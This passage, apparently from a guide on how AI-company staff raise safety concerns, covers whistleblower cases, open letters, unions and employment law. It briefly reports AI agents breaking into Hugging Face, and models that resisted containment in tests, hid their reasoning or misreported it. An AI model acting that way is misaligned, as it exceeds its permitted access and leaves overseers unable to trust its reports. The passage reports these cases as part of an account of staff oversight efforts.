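Microsoft said it had recommended that Jones use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones replied that he had used them, and quoted the message that closed his case. Microsoft later said that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI.

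The companies' denials dealt with the technique for bypassing the safeguards but did not settle his complaint about harmless requests. OpenAI had acknowledged in October 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 could occasionally produce suggestive images that nobody had asked for.

As a smaller remedy than withdrawing the product, Jones also suggested adding a warning to it and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". In his March letters, he wrote that Microsoft had done neither. Emails to the address for reporting responsible-AI problems went to five employees, and Jones received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that nobody forwarded reports about the product from that address to the leader's team.

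After the March letters, the tool blocked the prompt "pro choice" and requests for images of teenagers with assault rifles, The Decoder reported, citing CNBC. Jones had described both problems in his February post, so Microsoft had known about them for at least three weeks. The tool still produced violent car-crash scenes and still had copyright problems. In a statement reproduced by Neowin, Microsoft described the changes as part of its continuous work on safety filters. The timing suggests that publicity contributed to the changes, although they could have been part of an update already planned for that week.

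### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had helped propose datasheets, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of very large language models. It covered the energy needed to train them, the prejudices they learn from internet text and readers' tendency to mistake fluent output for understanding. In November managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

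Gebru wanted to know who had criticised the paper and what they had written. She sent a manager a list of conditions for removing her name from it, and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google could not meet them. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising Google's record on diversity and the way managers had handled her paper. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

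Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff she had resigned. He wrote that the paper ignored relevant research on saving energy and reducing bias, and that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before their deadline instead of the required two weeks. Some of her colleagues replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Timnit Gebru co-wrote, came out in 2021. Google's chief executive apologised for the effect of her departure on staff, and the company later promised new procedures for sensitive departures. It did not publish the findings of its internal inquiry. The apology and the new procedures concerned how Google managed its staff, and do not show that it changed a language model because of her warnings.

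### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI's security

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important technical secrets. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had first shown the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

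By his account, OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him an official warning. He says an HR employee told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He says the leak was a document of ideas on safety and security planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it, and says staff shared safety ideas this way all the time. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he considered already public. He also says OpenAI told him that his earlier warning over the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

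An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. She also said that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. Aschenbrenner concedes that he was not always diplomatic. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who was alarmed by his readiness to anger senior people, though a former colleague admired how he took responsibility for neglected ideas.

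The two sides also disagree about the order of events. Aschenbrenner says the incident came after he wrote the memo. The New York Times linked the memo to a breach in early 2023, in which a hacker stole details from an internal discussion forum. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach and told its board before he joined. Either the two sides mean different incidents or at least one account is wrong.

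The memo may have had some effect, because Aschenbrenner heard that the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security. The company told Fox Business that it had fixed the weakness behind the 2023 breach and was still investing in security, but it did not credit him.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy. She opposed a planned "adult mode", announced by chief executive Sam Altman in October 2025, that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Her objections concerned users' well-being and child safety, according to the brief summary in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026).

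OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that the company gave her a reason related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, the decision was unrelated to any issue she might have raised. When the news broke in February, OpenAI still planned to launch the feature.

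These articles all rely on one Wall Street Journal investigation, so their agreement does not add independent evidence. Her dismissal followed her opposition, but the timing alone does not show that her opposition caused it. OpenAI's stated reason does not rule out a connection either, because a company can receive a genuine complaint about someone and still treat her more harshly for being inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the complaint, the dates of her objections and OpenAI's records of similar cases.

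### Why public cases are mostly failures

None of these four people is known to have changed a product through an internal report alone. Jones came closest, but Microsoft blocked the requests only after he had written to the FTC. Other internal reports may have worked without becoming public. If Microsoft had fixed the problems when Jones first reported them, he would have had no reason to write to the FTC, and few people outside the company would have heard of him.

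OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but the public account does not name any employee as having raised concerns. An employee may have been decisive without being publicly named.

A successful warning can stay secret for years, even when the danger is large. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier realised that strong winds could bring down the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose structure he had designed. He told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night. The public did not find out until *The New Yorker* reported it in 1995, so people nearby could not judge the risk for themselves. LeMessurier had far more authority over the building than most engineers have over an AI product.

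Selection bias occurs when the cases people can see differ systematically from the ones they cannot. As a hypothetical example, suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns in a year, and their companies settle 900 properly and mishandle 100. If ten of the mishandled concerns and one of the others reach the press, about 91% of the public cases will be failures, although companies mishandled only 10% of the concerns.

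If companies had mishandled 500 of the 1,000 concerns, about 99% of the public cases would be failures. The two results would look nearly the same to a newspaper reader, even though one industry mishandles five times as many concerns as the other. The worse industry would have more public cases, but a reader could learn from that only by knowing how many concerns staff raised and how often each kind reaches the press. Nobody has those figures for AI companies.

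Some failures also never become public. An employee may accept a refusal, move to another team or leave under an agreement not to criticise the company. A labeller whose contract ends without explanation may not know that her report was the reason. Public cases exaggerate how often concerns fail, but they may also omit many failures, especially when the person who raised the concern had little power.

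The four people described here were unusually well placed. They included a vice-president, a senior engineer and the co-leader of a well-known research team. Aschenbrenner, the youngest, had influential contacts, and by October 2025 his new hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman. His career after OpenAI is a poor guide to what would happen to most engineers who lost their jobs.

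### Choosing the order of steps

Jones published his letter 13 days after his first report and five days after he wrote to OpenAI. Microsoft had already closed his case, so he had some reason to think waiting would achieve nothing. But he had not yet reached Microsoft's board, and the company could argue he had gone public too early. An engineer in his position could first write to a more senior person, attach the message closing the case and ask for an answer by a specific date.

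An employee who follows the internal steps in order may still be punished. Aschenbrenner went from colleagues to leaders to the board, which oversaw those leaders, and says he got a warning for it. Before contacting a director, an employee can ask Compliance in writing how to do so, or cite the part of the policy that allows it. Either step would make it harder for a hostile manager to claim later that the employee had broken a known rule, though it would not stop the manager from retaliating.

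Gebru's case shows the risk of attaching a resignation to a demand. She regarded her email as the start of a negotiation, but Google treated it as her resignation. Someone who wants to keep her job can make the same demand without mentioning a leaving date: "Please tell me who reviewed the paper and what they want us to change. I can't agree to remove my name until I know." She can decide separately, after taking advice, whether to resign over the answer.

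### Evidence and confidential material

Jones could answer Microsoft's claim about internal channels because he knew what the closing message had said and when it arrived. His strongest technical evidence was easy to check, because anyone with access to the tool could type "car accident" and look at the pictures. CNBC found that prompts he had used still worked. His claim about bypassing safeguards was harder for outsiders to judge, because it depended on a technique that he rightly did not publish and on what the companies counted as a bypass. It helps to report two concerns separately, so that a denial of one does not appear to settle both.

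In his public letter, he named the product and the type of harm but did not explain how to cause it. He sent the details to the companies that could fix the problem. This approach is sensible for any security flaw, since a full public description could help people exploit it.

Aschenbrenner removed what he thought was sensitive from his document, but OpenAI objected to a line he had left in. He relied on a custom of sharing ideas with outside researchers, which is difficult to prove if the company denies it. A short email to his manager would have protected him better: "I'd like feedback on the attached version from these three people. Is anything in it confidential?" Written approval would show that the employee had asked, though it would not settle every dispute.

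Collecting evidence can also create a new reason for dismissal. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Noting a document's title is safer than copying the document, as it is when reporting to a formal channel.

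### Why the reason for a dismissal is hard to prove

Employers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for raising a concern. They may also have more than one motive, and the managers involved may disagree about which mattered most. To judge a dismissal, it helps to ask whether the company would have dismissed the person for the same conduct if she had never raised the concern. Nobody can observe that directly, but some facts make one answer more likely.

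| Question | Would support the employee's account | Would support the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| When did the company learn of the alleged misconduct? | While searching her files after she raised the concern | Before she raised it |
| How did it treat others who did the same thing? | It ignored them or gave them a warning | It dismissed them too |
| Who made the decision? | The managers whose work she had criticised | People who did not know about the concern |
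| What did her earlier reviews contain? | Praise until shortly after the concern | The same complaints for some time |

Several of Aschenbrenner's claims would fit the middle column. He says he had been promoted a few months before, that colleagues shared similar documents freely, and that OpenAI found his while searching his digital records. He also says a company lawyer had first asked him about his views on AI and his loyalty. These claims would be strong evidence if colleagues or records confirmed them, but most of the public detail comes from him. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment, and the company's later denial was brief.

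A company may stay silent to protect a colleague who complained, or because its lawyers advise against discussing a former employee, so its silence does not prove that it is hiding something. An employee can rely less on the company's records by writing down what happened soon after each meeting and sending the manager a short, factual summary. For example, she might write, "You told me today that I should not have sent the memo to the board. Please tell me which policy this breached." If the manager replies, she has his reason in writing before anyone has decided to dismiss her.

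## Raising concerns together with colleagues

Joint action means several employees raising the same AI safety concern together, for example by signing one letter or refusing the same task. This spreads the personal risk. A manager can fire one engineer who objects to the voice-copying tool, but if 14 of the product's 22 engineers object, firing them all would probably end the product. Joint action also shows senior managers how many employees share the concern, which they cannot learn from one employee's memo.

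A company may also worry about losing people it would struggle to replace. Andrias, a law professor who studies labour, argues in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that engineers who build generative AI have more power than they may realise because they are expensive to hire and train.

However, raising a concern as a group doesn't spread the risk evenly. Managers can easily identify the person who drafted a letter and collected the names, and they can punish a few people instead of everyone. More signatures also don't strengthen weak evidence. If 14 people sign a letter based on one engineer's test, the director still has only one test as evidence, so a colleague should repeat it first.

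### Forms of joint action

| Form | What employees do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal letter | Sign one request to someone who can grant it | Managers can ignore it |
| Question at a staff meeting | Ask a leader for an answer in front of colleagues | The leader can give a prepared reply |
| Employee group | Meet regularly and share what they know | It can collapse when its organisers leave |
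| Refusal of work | Decline a task or project together | The company may discipline them or reassign the task |
| Union | Choose representatives to negotiate for everyone in a defined group of staff | Recognition can take months, and the law may limit the subjects |
| Public statement | Address the government or the public | Nobody inside the company has to respond |

Colleagues often try several ways of raising a concern together, one after another. A Google DeepMind employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that the company had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures. Colleagues then raised the subject at staff meetings and got "non-answers" that the communications team had written. Leaders have less room to give a non-answer when staff ask for a name or a date, such as "Who approved the launch without a consent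 check, and when will that person review the decision?"

Employees outside the specialist AI laboratories also act together. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter about the harm they expected from their company's AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

### Writing a joint letter

Suppose the director has refused the engineer's request for a real consent check on the voice-copying tool. She could organise a letter as follows:

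1. She talks to colleagues one at a time, away from the company's messaging system. She includes someone who is likely to disagree, because his objections show her what the letter has to answer.
2. The group agrees on one request that the director has the power to grant. Each extra demand may cost signatures.
3. A second engineer repeats the test, and the group takes out any confidential details that the director doesn't need.
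4. A person everyone trusts collects the names and promises to deliver the letter only if at least ten people sign.
5. The group sends it to the director, and names two people who can meet him.
6. Before sending it, they discuss what to do if he refuses. Some may be willing to escalate but not to stop work.

The minimum in the fourth step helps people who would sign as one of ten but not as one of two. If only four sign, the director never learns who they were. The letter could read:

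> We are 14 of the 22 engineers who work on voice copying. Anyone can copy a stranger's voice from a 30-second public video by ticking a box. Two of us did this separately, in under five minutes each. Please postpone the launch on 2 November until the tool requires the speaker to read out a random sentence. We think this check would take two weeks to build. We would like an answer by 23 October. If you decide to launch without it, please tell us why and what evidence would change your mind.

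### Google's military contracts in 2018 and 2026

The best-known success began in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They demanded that Google cancel the project, and that it adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They also warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent.

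Employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting, according to Andrias. A dozen people resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes this decision to the internal protest. Google also published principles promising not to build AI weapons.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and its AI chief cited global competition as the reason. Maven also continued after Google withdrew. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the US has used it to choose targets in the Iran war.

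In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). The employees argued that Google could not check any promised limits on a classified network, because its representatives could not know how the military was using its models. Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon the same day.

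The contract states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* said the "not intended" wording had no legal weight. The contract therefore mentions the employees' worries but lacks the control that would have addressed them.

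Several differences could explain why one letter worked and the other failed. The 2018 letter had more than six times as many signatures, and Google could let the Maven contract expire instead of breaking it. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven AI companies, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), so a refusal by Google would have left the work to rivals. The 2026 letter also went out only hours before the signing.

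Some staff had objected much earlier. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies had already signed a public letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions. The researcher Alex Turner also lobbied senior people at Google. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that managers insisted Google would not give in, and that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed. Starting early was not enough in this case, though it may still be necessary.

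### A Right to Warn and its four demands

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). TIME reported that eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Only one of the seven named signatories still worked for a company that the letter addressed.

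They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not solve this, because they focus on illegal acts and many AI risks are legal. The signatories made four demands, which companies have met unevenly:

| Demand | What companies have done since | Met? |
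|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested shares for it | OpenAI released most former staff from such bans in May 2024, just before the letter. Google has changed its terms for new staff in Britain | Partly |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but these go to the company first | Partly |
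| A culture of open criticism, including in public, that protects trade secrets | Some current staff criticise the pace of AI development under their own names | In practice, at some companies |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential risk information after other processes fail | OpenAI treats taking documents out of its systems as theft unless the law protects it | No sign of it |

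OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns four months after the letter. The row over its exit agreements had begun before the letter, so the letter probably added to existing pressure.

Google's change came more than two years later. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff for life from criticising the company. The researcher Andreas Kirsch says he challenged this in a formal disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work. On 21 October he published the clause, and the engineer Sofia Liguori, who had also resigned, mentioned it to the BBC. Colleagues checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence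 Criticism*. The clause remains in existing contracts, so employees have only the executive's assurance that it won't be enforced.

Critics complained that the letter gave the public little idea of the dangers. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, objected that the signatories wrote about agreements instead of subjects such as bias or loss of control. The signatories could reply that the agreements prevented them from giving details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identified a different weakness, which is that after staff speak out, a company may dissolve their team and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Demanding a named owner for that work would at least make this harder to do quietly.

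### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked only for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, and did not ask any company to slow down now.

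*Pacing the Frontier*, a launch-day copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By September the total was nearly 1,400, according to *Gambling with our lives*, KSL's reprint of a CNN report. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

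OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore good evidence that many staff and executives agreed, but not that staff changed their executives' minds. Even so, almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names, and some of them may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the request.

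The mild wording helped to attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi points out that people could sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary yet, or agreeing on how bad the risks were. He thinks the letter said about as much as it could while still getting so many people to sign. The mild wording also meant that no company had to do anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Staff could make the same request to their own employers.

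A joint statement by employees of several companies also suits a problem that no single employer can solve. Some companies fear that an agreement among themselves to pause would break competition law, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. A government-backed scheme could reduce that difficulty.

### Unions and refusal of work

Google DeepMind's London staff have gone further towards unionising than staff at any other frontier AI developer. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a bid for union recognition. That figure covers only union members, so it does not show what most staff in the office wanted.

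The organisers asked for an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Talks with Google produced no agreement. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed a WIRED report. Google DeepMind said it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith.

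As of 1 December, a vote was expected soon. If more people vote yes than no, the unions will negotiate for about 1,200 staff, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Organising in Britain has also become easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices after a new law gave unions a right of access.

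Semafor notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A right to refuse certain tasks looks more like a working condition than Google's choice of customers does, so it may be easier to win. It would protect the person who refuses, though the company could still give the work to someone else.

Some DeepMind staff have considered a "research strike", in which they would stop work expected to significantly improve products such as the Gemini assistant. Liguori tried something similar alone. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced its Pentagon contract. She later concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Her method is risky to copy, because taking sick leave while healthy can give an employer a separate reason to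 discipline an employee.

A narrow refusal is easier to defend than a broad one. If a team's five evaluators all decline to sign a false statement that they tested a model, the release lacks their sign-off. They can offer to run the test or to record that it wasn't run. The company can appoint a new signatory, but that person will have to explain why five evaluators would not sign.

### Labellers and raters who work for contractors

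Labellers and raters often work for an outside firm, which makes joint action harder. A labeller's employer may share her concern about medical records in a training file, but the client controls the data and does not employ her. If she and her colleagues stop work, the client may be able to move the job to another supplier.

Under US law, a company has to bargain only with its own employees, Andrias explains, while AI depends on engineers, annotators and content moderators at many firms. Workers can still organise, as contracted Google workers in Pittsburgh did when they voted to unionise in 2019.

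Labellers can reduce their risk by reporting a pattern together. For example, six people who have each seen medical records can send their supervisor one list of file identifiers. Engineers at the client can help by asking their employer to accept such reports directly and to prevent the supplier from punishing anyone who makes one. The policy that the Maven signatories wanted would have barred contractors from building weapons, but the signatories did not ask for contractors' staff to have a right to object.

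### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In Hirschman's terms, he used his exit to exercise voice.

His post gained attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to KSL. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had confirmed some of his claims. KSL puts Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years below 10%, while The Irish Times puts it above 10%. Hubinger also clarified that Anthropic's risk report rates the danger from present models as low. Anthropic said that it had always been open about the risks and built models with some of the strongest safeguards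 in the industry.

One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". The Irish Times reports that over the next few days, staff at several companies urged executives to pause development. Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

The order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused the executives' statements. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack in July. Altman had said that month that the industry might need to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist had published a warning just before Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long, and he could already have been working on it. Coxon probably made the subject harder to avoid that week, but no public evidence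 links his departure to a cancelled release or a paused training run.

Coxon's case doesn't show that resigning works better than raising concerns from inside. He was a relatively junior researcher, and his claims became much more credible when a senior colleague who had stayed confirmed them. By resigning, he also gave up his access to the internal discussions where the details of any slowdown would be settled.

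Two days after his announcement, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin publicised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its aims include stronger safeguards and helping workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people who stayed in their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition could give another option to people thinking of leaving, but it is too new to judge by results.

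### Staff who doubt that new models are safe to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had become difficult to contain in tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems, but by November others wanted to stop training new models altogether, rather than stop only individual launches.

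OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Anthropic's reply correctly identifies a gap in withholding models from the public, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running internally at a developer. A group that asks only for "no release" could get its demand without removing that danger. It would do better to ask what its company allows a model to do internally and who can stop the model.

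Two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, are enough to show that the debate exists, but not what share of staff holds each view.

### Are signatures good evidence?

Employees choose whether to sign an open letter, so the signatures don't show what the rest of the staff think. People who don't sign may disagree, fear the consequences or not have seen the letter. A staff survey with the same wording gives a better estimate of overall support. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 700 answer anonymously and 420 of them support a delay. Support across the company is then between 42%, if everyone who didn't answer opposes the delay, and 72%, if they all support it. Managers can then debate the decision itself rather than whether the signatories are a small, vocal minority.

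Critics also suspect that letters change what companies say more than what they do. The cases give some support for this: *Pacing the Frontier* produced endorsements, and the 2026 letter to Pichai did not stop the contract. But the Maven protest ended a contract, and the dispute over the lifetime clause changed the terms for new staff. Both successes involved something the company could change by itself, but so did the failed Pentagon request. This suggests that a clear demand helps but may not outweigh a valuable customer and competitors willing to take the work.

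The loss of worried staff is a harder problem to solve. Liguori had spent a year organising at DeepMind before she resigned, and Turner and Kirsch left too. People who leave can speak more freely, as the dispute over the clause showed, but the group loses their knowledge and their votes. An employee group can limit the damage by making sure at least two people know each contact and commitment, and by asking anyone who leaves to hand over unfinished work.

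### What US labour law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects many private-sector employees in the United States who act together for "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this concerted activity. The protection covers workers without a union, and can cover one person who speaks for a group or tries to start one.

The action must concern the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a case about a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage among other things, the Supreme Court accepted that political advocacy can qualify. It also recognised that the link to employees' interests can become too weak for an action to qualify.

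This protection may not cover concerns about risks to the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that it did not protect two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The board reasoned that the employees were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. A letter about fraudsters who might use the voice-copying tool on elderly people could be unprotected for the same reason.

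Evaluators who have two days for tests that need ten, and who expect to be blamed for anything they miss, have a complaint about their workload as well as about safety. A letter that raises both is more likely to be legally protected. The group should mention working conditions only if they really are part of the problem, and should get legal advice before sending a letter that could get people fired.

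How colleagues raise a concern also matters. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 28 people after sit-ins at its offices over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, though the organisers put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had disrupted work inside its buildings, but some of the workers said many of those dismissed had not gone in. HR NEWS reports that the workers complained to the labour board and that no outcome has become public. Employees can also lose protection if they publicly attack the company's product without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute.

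The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a team leader who can hire or discipline people may have no protection when she signs the same letter as her team. A freelance labeller may also be unprotected. People generally have six months to complain to the board.

Andrias describes the penalties for illegally dismissing people who organise as "nearly nonexistent". Engineers who win their case usually get their old job back and their lost pay, but even a strong case could take two years, which may be too late to affect the product if the company has already launched it.

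## Retaliation, legal protection and reporting outside the company

Whistleblower laws protect some people from punishment when they report wrongdoing or danger. Protection usually depends on who the reporter is, what she reports and whom she tells, so an engineer can be right about a danger and still have no legal claim if her company dismisses her for reporting it.

### Why a company's promise may not be enforceable

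OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including against staff who report in good faith to an outside authority. A manager who retaliates can be fired, but the employee may still be unable to sue under the policy. According to AIWI, an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it grants them explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

Most American employees work "at will", so either side can end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. Contracts at US technology companies typically keep employment at will, regardless of any promises in staff policies. Some American courts have enforced clear promises in staff handbooks, but a signed at-will clause makes them much harder to enforce. In Britain and most of the EU, employers generally need a valid reason to dismiss established staff.

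The promise is still useful because an employee can quote it to HR and it may cover more than the law does. For example, OpenAI lists Congress among the outside authorities its staff may contact. California's law on frontier AI protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. An employee who wrote to a senator might therefore be covered by her employer's promise but not by that law.

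Company lawyers who receive a report have to act in the company's interest, not the reporter's. AIWI also notes that OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over its investigations. This privilege keeps communications between lawyers and their clients secret. If OpenAI claimed it, an employee suing for retaliation might never see what the investigator found.

### Contract terms and the Kokotajlo case

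A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to share the company's private information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if they use only public facts. AI companies also pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn over several years. Employees often cannot sell this equity without the company's cooperation, which can give the company power over them even after they leave.

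OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in April 2024. Its exit papers asked him to accept a lifelong non-disparagement clause. He refused to sign, although refusing put equity he had already earned at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo has said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

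In May the news site Vox reported the terms, which also barred people who signed from mentioning that the agreement existed. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former staff from the clause, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. He later helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter.

Publicity led OpenAI to back down before any court had decided whether it could cancel the equity. A clause like this can keep people quiet even if it is unenforceable, because an employee has to risk her savings to find out. Kokotajlo accepted that risk, but a colleague with a mortgage or a visa that depended on her job might reasonably have signed.

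Several laws limit such contracts. US securities rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the SEC. In Britain, a contract term is void if it would prevent a disclosure that whistleblower law protects. The lifetime clause in some Google DeepMind contracts therefore could not lawfully have stopped a researcher from making a protected report to a regulator, but it might have stopped her from criticising the company in an interview.

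### Who the law protects in December 2026

| Law | Who has protection | Subject of the report | Who may receive it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit, an urgent court order and legal fees |
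| California's general law, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit, and a fine of up to $10,000 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | A breach of EU law in certain areas, including AI | The company or a designated authority, and the public in limited cases | Set by each country |
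| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, environmental damage, or concealment of these | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator, and others under stricter conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC | The job back, and double back pay |

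#### California

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. A court may have to decide how broadly to read the definition, which could cover everyone in information security or only part of a safety team.

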